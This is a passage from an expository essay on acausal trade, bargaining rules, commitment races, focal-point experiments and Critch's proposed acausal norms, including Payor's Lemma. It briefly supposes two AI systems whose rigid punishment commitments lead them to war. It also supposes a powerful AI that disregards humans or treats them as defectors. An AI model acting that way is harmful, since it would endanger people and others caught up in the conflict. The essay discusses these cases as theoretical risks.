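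Treutlein's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 2. The second agent also has a spiteful option, which gives the first agent −3 and the second 2 if the first defects. Nash's rule gives both agents 4 if it starts from the selfish default of 3 each. If it starts from the spiteful outcome as the threat point, it gives the first agent 2.5 and the second 4.75, which leaves the first worse off than if both had defected.

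Treutlein shows that this outcome is still a dependency equilibrium, so evidential reasoning alone does not exclude it. Threats may still not matter in ECL, because nobody can voice one and an agent that refuses to reward coercion gives others no reason to attempt it. But if agents decide what to do by working out how a hypothetical negotiation would go, they may also work out what threats would be made in it. Whether a proposal is extortion or a fair trade can depend on which default the agents assume. Armstrong adds that an agent can be threatened only if others can set back its goals from a distance.

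The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, warns that threat-based rules encourage agents to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. Under one such rule, an agent that gains the ability to do something its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not doing it. Diffractor blames the axiom that having more options should never leave an agent worse off. But in the game of chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could demand that the driver sometimes swerve too.

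Diffractor instead proposes a fallback in which each agent responds as well as it can to the other, with the surplus split evenly from there. An agent then can't choose a fallback only because the other hates it. Many games have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor knows no principled way to choose among them. There is only one, the selfish default, when each agent's best act doesn't depend on what the others do, as with Alice and Bob. A commenter doubts that Diffractor's distinction holds for agents that choose whole policies, because such an agent has a good reason to plan to go straight when bargaining fails if that plan makes the opponent give way.

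Agents may also try to fix the terms by committing early. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose acts solely for their consequences. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it has learned about whenever resisting would be worse for it, so each agent wants to commit first. The order depends on whether an agent has learned of the other's commitment before it chooses, so the first to commit need not be the earlier in time. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is worse in acausal bargaining, where agents examine each other's reasoning and cannot bluff, so they have an incentive to commit before they have thought things through.

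Two agents that make commitments without knowing about each other can lock in a disastrous outcome. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's rule allows, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Years later they meet and end up at war. For Alice and Bob, the two rules give each agent payoffs that differ by less than 0.01, so even a trivial disagreement could set off the punishments. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's proposal, however, would lose very little from a difference that small. Kokotajlo is also not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

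### Leaving the common deal

With more than two agents, some may do better by making a deal only among themselves. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each without a deal. The first two can help each other at little loss to themselves and can also help the third, but the third can do little for either of them. Nash's rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, even though the third still uses all its resources for itself. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

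A deal is stable, or "in the core", if no group of agents could make all its members better off by leaving. Treutlein proves that a stable deal always exists if each agent's utility is the sum of what the separate agents produce for it. The proof assumes that when a group leaves, the remaining agents respond with efficient compromises of their own and not with threats.

A stable deal may still leave somebody worse off than the selfish default. In another example, the default gives three agents 5, 5 and 15, because what the first two do for themselves also benefits the third. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and the third falls to 5. No stable deal in this game is at least as good for everyone as the default. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the selfish default as the disagreement point, since the third agent cannot count on the other two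 to remain selfish.

### Testing focal points when interests conflict

Bargaining rules can work as Schelling points only if agents recognize the obvious answer and accept it even when it favors someone else. Experiments with people suggest that accepting it is hard. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, a ten-cent difference between the players' payoffs was enough to stop the label X from helping them choose the same option.

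Larger differences did not restore coordination. When one player got $5 and the other got $6 or $10, Isoni and colleagues report expected match rates of 46 and 47 per cent, still below the 50 per cent that coin tosses would produce. Most players in these games chose the option that paid them more. In the ten-cent game, by contrast, the players who would get more from X chose it less often than the others did. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes improved coordination when both players got the same payoff but not when their payoffs differed.

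In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) made the task look more like bargaining. Each player had a base on a board that also held two discs with money values. The players privately claimed discs, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games each disc was closer to a different player's base, which suggested who should take which, while in others the positions gave no hint. The table shows how much of the available money randomly paired players could expect to earn.

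| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No hint from position |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The hint helped with a mild conflict, but its effect was not statistically significant when one disc was worth ten times the other. Unequal payoffs only partly explain the difficulty. In a later experiment, players agreed more often when they had nothing to compete over because the same player would get more under either agreement, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. Hiding the other player's payoffs did not help much. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, although this could not help them coordinate. Isoni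 and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found that some players declined an advantage the discs' positions gave them.

These experiments are harsher than Alice and Bob's situation because any mismatch loses the whole gain. They are closer to the case where each agent helps only if the other follows the same terms. Most also use arbitrary cues, such as a label or a position, whereas Treutlein hopes agents will converge on a principle.

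People can also disagree about which principle applies. In a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players could share £10 if they pooled four aces. When one player contributed three aces, the money could be split evenly or in proportion to the aces. Of the players with three aces, 52 per cent asked for £5, only 12 per cent asked for £7.50, and 24 per cent asked for £6, a round number in between.

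In a 1979 experiment, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of players divide 100 points. Each point gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which could be larger for one player than for the other. Under Nash's rule each player gets 50 points whatever the prizes are worth, because rescaling a player's utility doesn't change the split. Players who knew only their own prize often chose that split, while those who knew both prizes often equalized their expected winnings instead. Acausal traders with no common currency are more like the players who knew only their own prize, although Roth and Malouf's players could negotiate.

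## Shared norms reached by reasoning instead of simulation

Under any of these rules, an agent still has to guess which rule its partner uses. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the mathematician Andrew Critch argues that civilizations should worry less about particular partners and more about which rules of conduct almost everyone could endorse. He uses "acausal norm" to mean a rule that separate civilizations could each arrive at by reasoning about what the others would endorse.

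### From one partner to a society

Critch begins with a common story about acausal trade. Civilization A values animal welfare, and civilization B values beautiful paperclips. A simulates B to find out whether B would look after some animals if A made some paperclips. But B's decision depends on A's, so the simulated B simulates A, which in turn simulates B again. If every simulation is complete, the process never ends.

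Critch first changes the story by having A and B write arguments or formal proofs about each other. An argument can refer to itself without containing a full copy of itself, so it can be finite. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* replied that some simulation may still be worthwhile. A civilization could avoid the nesting by filling in the results of inner simulations from other simulations, and it might use both simulation and argument if each has diminishing returns.

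The second change is to appeal to many partners at once instead of one at a time. A civilization that produces what many others value can be rewarded by all of them. Armstrong expects agents with simple, common goals to trade well for a similar reason. Critch thinks that some concepts about as simple as paperclips have much wider appeal. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* asked who belongs to this wider group. In ECL, it would be everyone who honestly tries to cooperate, which excludes agents that try to exploit the arrangement.

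Critch points out that civilizations also influence what the others value or tolerate. They can support norms against harming third parties, and such norms are as easy to write down as trades. They can also refuse certain trades, as countries do in an embargo. A refusal has an effect only if others predict it, like the refusal of a greedy offer in Yudkowsky's game. Critch gives each civilization "some kind of vote" on the norms but doesn't specify how much each vote counts, which is itself a question about how to divide power.

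### Payor's Lemma

Critch uses Payor's Lemma, a result by James Payor, as an example of an argument that refers to itself without an endless regress. If □*x* means "*x* is provable", the lemma states that whenever □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, *x* is provable.

The proof uses two standard rules. If a statement is provable, then so is the statement that it is provable. If "*a* implies *b*" is provable, then "*a* is provable" implies "*b* is provable". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch translates each line of the proof into words, taking *x* to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. The group is "trustworthy" if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if it can prove that it will.

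| Line | Why it holds | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | A true statement follows from anything | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | Both rules, applied to line 1 | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
| 3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | The lemma's assumption | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4. □*x* → *x* | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
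| 5. □(□*x* → *x*) | The first rule, applied to line 4 | The group is provably trustworthy |
| 6. *x* | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

Suppose the staple-lover and the green-lover know each other's decision rules, and let *x* be the statement that both carry out the staple deal. Each does its part if it can prove □*x* → *x*, meaning that provable cooperation would lead to actual cooperation. If such a proof exists, both agents find it and cooperate, which is what line 3 requires. The lemma then shows that they cooperate without either having to simulate the other.

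The rule also protects each agent from being exploited. Löb's theorem states that whenever □*x* → *x* is provable, *x* is provable too. If the staple-lover cooperates, it has proved □*x* → *x*, so *x*, the statement that both agents cooperate, is also provable. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the green-lover must be cooperating too.

But the same proof works if *x* stands for the green deal. If the staple-lover's rule refers to the staple deal and the green-lover's refers to the green deal, neither finds the proof it needs, so they don't trade. The lemma shows how two agents can rely on each other once they have the same deal in mind, but not how they come to have the same one in mind.

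In the lemma, "provable" covers proofs of any length, and no real agent can search through all of them. In a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, such agents can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without being exploited.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* on LessWrong agreed that acausal trade would mostly rely on abstract reasoning, but doubted that proofs are the right model of it. Searching for proofs is intractable in general, and nobody knows a natural way to extend the results much beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Those programs can read each other's code, whereas acausal traders may not even know who their partners are. The reviewer still expects superrationality to have a mathematical justification, but a different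 one. According to *Payor's Lemma* (2026), a LessWrong reference page, the lemma might have a probabilistic version, which could let agents cooperate under uncertainty.

Critch thinks moral reflection has a similar structure to the lemma. Somebody deciding whether to obey a norm can ask whether it would make sense for people to obey it after asking themselves the same question. The lemma shows that reasoning of this form can reach a conclusion, even though it sounds circular. Critch suggests that moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have been doing roughly this for a long time. The comparison with the lemma is an analogy, and the lemma doesn't show which norms would pass the test.

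### Consent at the boundary

Critch's main candidates for acausal norms concern boundaries, which separate an inside from an outside, as cell membranes, skin, fences, computer firewalls and national borders do. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Get my consent before entering my home" is therefore a norm of this kind, unlike "copy each season's fashions." Critch also thinks one company shouldn't have free access to another's bank accounts, and that people who let others influence their beliefs should be given true and helpful ones. By the same norm, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, and civilizations with no causal contact should get consent before filling each other's surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas.

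In reply to a commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, Critch explained why norms about boundaries such as skin and fences might be Schelling points. These boundaries exist regardless of what anyone thinks of them, so a person reflecting on a norm about them can easily imagine many others reflecting on the same norm.

Critch leaves the full argument for another time. The LessWrong reviewer found the idea somewhat plausible but far from clear, and noted that Critch had produced little mathematics to support it. The reviewer also thinks that human morality is partly a product of human biology and life on Earth, while acausal norms may depend on facts that humans don't know. For example, most civilizations might have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals, and there might be a norm against them that nobody on Earth has heard of. Critch expects the norms to allow for civilizations that need time to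 work them out, because everyone would prefer norms that aren't impossibly hard to discover. That allowance might excuse a civilization for not knowing a norm, but it wouldn't help the civilization discover it.

Consent is also difficult to apply without contact. Agents that can't ask for consent have to infer what the others would accept. In fully acausal trade, no agent enters another's universe. An agent can still harm another by making things the other hates, but it makes them in its own universe, where it crosses no obvious boundary. The consent norm may therefore not cover the threats that matter most in acausal bargaining.

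Humans often break acausal norms, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. The reviewer doubts that even an AI that followed them would be kind to humans. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, but a powerful agent has less to fear if they are not. It might not consider humans advanced enough to matter, or it might treat them as defectors because of how humans treat animals.

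In 2026 Critch answered a similar objection from another commenter, who thought the norm would be to exploit the powerless. Critch speculated that most beings would want protection in case they lost their own power, so they would support a norm of mercy. Agents can still want this insurance after they exist, unlike Armstrong's insurance against never existing. But it appeals least to agents that are confident of staying powerful.

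### A game about moral questions

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) is Critch's attempt to show how beings with no shared history could agree on some norms. It begins with three versions of a problem in which two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, during the day, without naming a time or place:

- In version A, one of them has lost their phone and computer. The other might not know this, and might have sent instructions.
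- In version B, all communication in Paris has failed. Both know this, both know that the other knows, and so on.
- In version C, ten randomly chosen people have the same problem, and everyone is trying to go where most of the group will go.

Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in every version, but to be more confident in B than in A and most confident in C. Part of the reason is that the majority in a larger random group is more likely to match the majority in the population. If 60 per cent of a population would choose one of two answers, a majority of three random people will choose it about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

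Critch adds a "participation effect". Walking across Paris takes time, so people stay home if they are too unsure of the answer. In a larger group each person is more confident, so more people set out, which further raises everyone's confidence. The effect works only if people are confident enough to begin with. Critch has tried such questions on groups of strangers but gives no figures.

Critch then applies the idea to any multiple-choice question *Q* and population *P*. *S*(*P*, *Q*) is the question of what the most common answer to *Q* would be if the members of *P* answered with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer. People might hesitate over "Is Asia big?" because they don't know what it is being compared with, but they would find it much easier to guess that most people would answer "yes" in such a game. The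 cosmic version, *C*(*Q*), is the same question with all plausible kinds of intelligent civilization as the population.

Critch's main example is the question of whether stealing is good or bad. Stealing here means taking resources from inside an agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. "Bad" means only that stealing counts against an action, so there can be exceptions. Critch argues that any group with plans and resources needs some of them to stay stable, and that constant defense against theft is wasteful. It is easy to describe a successful civilization that condemns stealing and hard to describe one that praises it. Respondents would notice this difference, expect others to notice it, and answer "bad".

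The norm also helps individuals within a group, groups within a civilization, and perhaps civilizations that deal with each other. Critch expects civilizations with such norms to grow larger and so to make up more of the cosmic population.

A simple argument can still point to the wrong answer. Suppose 10 per cent of respondents would call something good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who knew only the simple reasons might wrongly guess that "bad" was the more common answer.

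### What agents would answer and what they would do

Critch distinguishes the answer to *C*(*Q*) from whether stealing is bad and from how civilizations behave. For example, in some communities Critch knew, everyone would have guessed that the common answer about premarital sex was "bad", though most people were having it. A norm could be the cosmic answer even if only 1 per cent of the population followed it, as long as the opposite norm was harder to defend and had almost no followers.

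This makes the argument easier to defend but less useful for acausal trade. A trader needs to know whether distant agents will give something up for its benefit, and their answers in a hypothetical game don't establish that. Oliver Habryka, commenting on *Schelling Goodness*, suggested that the cosmic answer to whether you should follow your own morality or the cosmic answer is to follow your own. Critch found that reasonable and argued only that cosmic norms deserve some weight. Following them could make an agent easier to recognize as a cooperative partner and save it from unnecessary conflict.

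Other commenters thought the answer depended on how the question was worded. A civilization that robs outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the common answer, but find the question unnatural. Asked separately about insiders and outsiders, it might answer that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that groups are members of larger systems, so theft between groups harms those systems just as theft between individuals harms a group. But Critch allowed that "outsiders" might be the common answer to the question of whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders.

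That reply depends on the groups belonging to a system that can thrive or fail. Another commenter asked about stealing from civilizations that have no causal connection to one's own. Critch expects that morality will eventually rely on a broader notion of causation, based on computation, so that these civilizations would no longer be a special case. The commenter asked whether anything selects for civilizations that think this way. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to fully acausal trade, because a civilization that ignores the interests of unreachable strangers loses no trade and provokes no wars by doing so. Competition between civilizations therefore gives no direct reason to expect the norm to extend that far. Civilizations might still extend it out of habit, having learned it from dealing with neighbors.

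The researcher Wei Dai doubted that every civilization would even ask about stealing. Dai regularly shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and gives their resources to others. A civilization made up of agents that all serve one superintelligence might routinely treat its members this way, and either approve of it or never think of it as a moral issue. Critch replied that *C*(*Q*) is defined by stipulating that everyone is answering the same question, whether or not real civilizations ask it. Dai's objection therefore doesn't undermine the definition, but agents that have never considered a norm can't be counted on to follow it.

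The answer also depends on the population. A Parisian commenter first thought of meeting in the square in front of Notre-Dame, the historic center from which French road distances are measured. When the commenter asked Google's Gemini model, it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Likewise, the cosmic answer could depend on whether each civilization counts equally, and on whether the population includes bacteria or a single agent that has consumed its planet.

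Critch suggests reducing this dependence by starting with one distribution over possible minds, asking what distributions those minds would consider suitably general, and averaging those distributions. This step can be repeated to see whether the result converges. Critch has no proof, but thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would remain the answer from any starting distribution that somebody sincerely considered general.

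### Which deals the norms exclude

Critch uses the same argument to conclude that mutually beneficial trade is good. If benefit is measured by utility, this norm excludes some of the compromises considered for Alice and Bob. Maximizing the sum of their utilities leaves Bob worse off than no trade, and maximizing the sum after equalizing the variances leaves Alice worse off. But the norm gives no basis for choosing among the deals that benefit both.

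Agents could instead ask for the cosmic answer to "Which bargaining rule should we use?", since *S*(*P*, *Q*) allows any number of options. Critch's argument works best when only one answer has a short justification, but Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both do. Critch points out that exact ties are very unlikely, so one answer is almost certainly the most common even if nobody can tell which, but two traders can't use an answer they can't work out. Unlike the people meeting in Paris, the traders also care which deal they reach, and conflicting interests make focal points less reliable.

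A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked why civilizations would need norms when each could work out its values and merge its utility function with everyone else's. Critch replied that they would need norms to merge. They would have to decide whether to multiply utilities, as in Nash's bargaining rule, or add them, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. They would also need protection from any agent that exaggerated its preferences to get more weight. And they would have to check that no alliance of civilizations could overturn the result, a condition similar to Treutlein's requirement that no group can do better by leaving.

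Critch cites Garrabrant's view that multiplying the parties' utilities is more like having a boundary between them, while adding the utilities is more like having none. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains, which is zero if either party gains nothing, so neither can be sacrificed for the other. A sum can increase even while one party loses. A norm of respecting boundaries might therefore favor Nash's rule over maximizing a sum. But it gives no clear reason to prefer Nash's rule to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which also protects both parties. The agents would also still need to agree on what happens without a deal.
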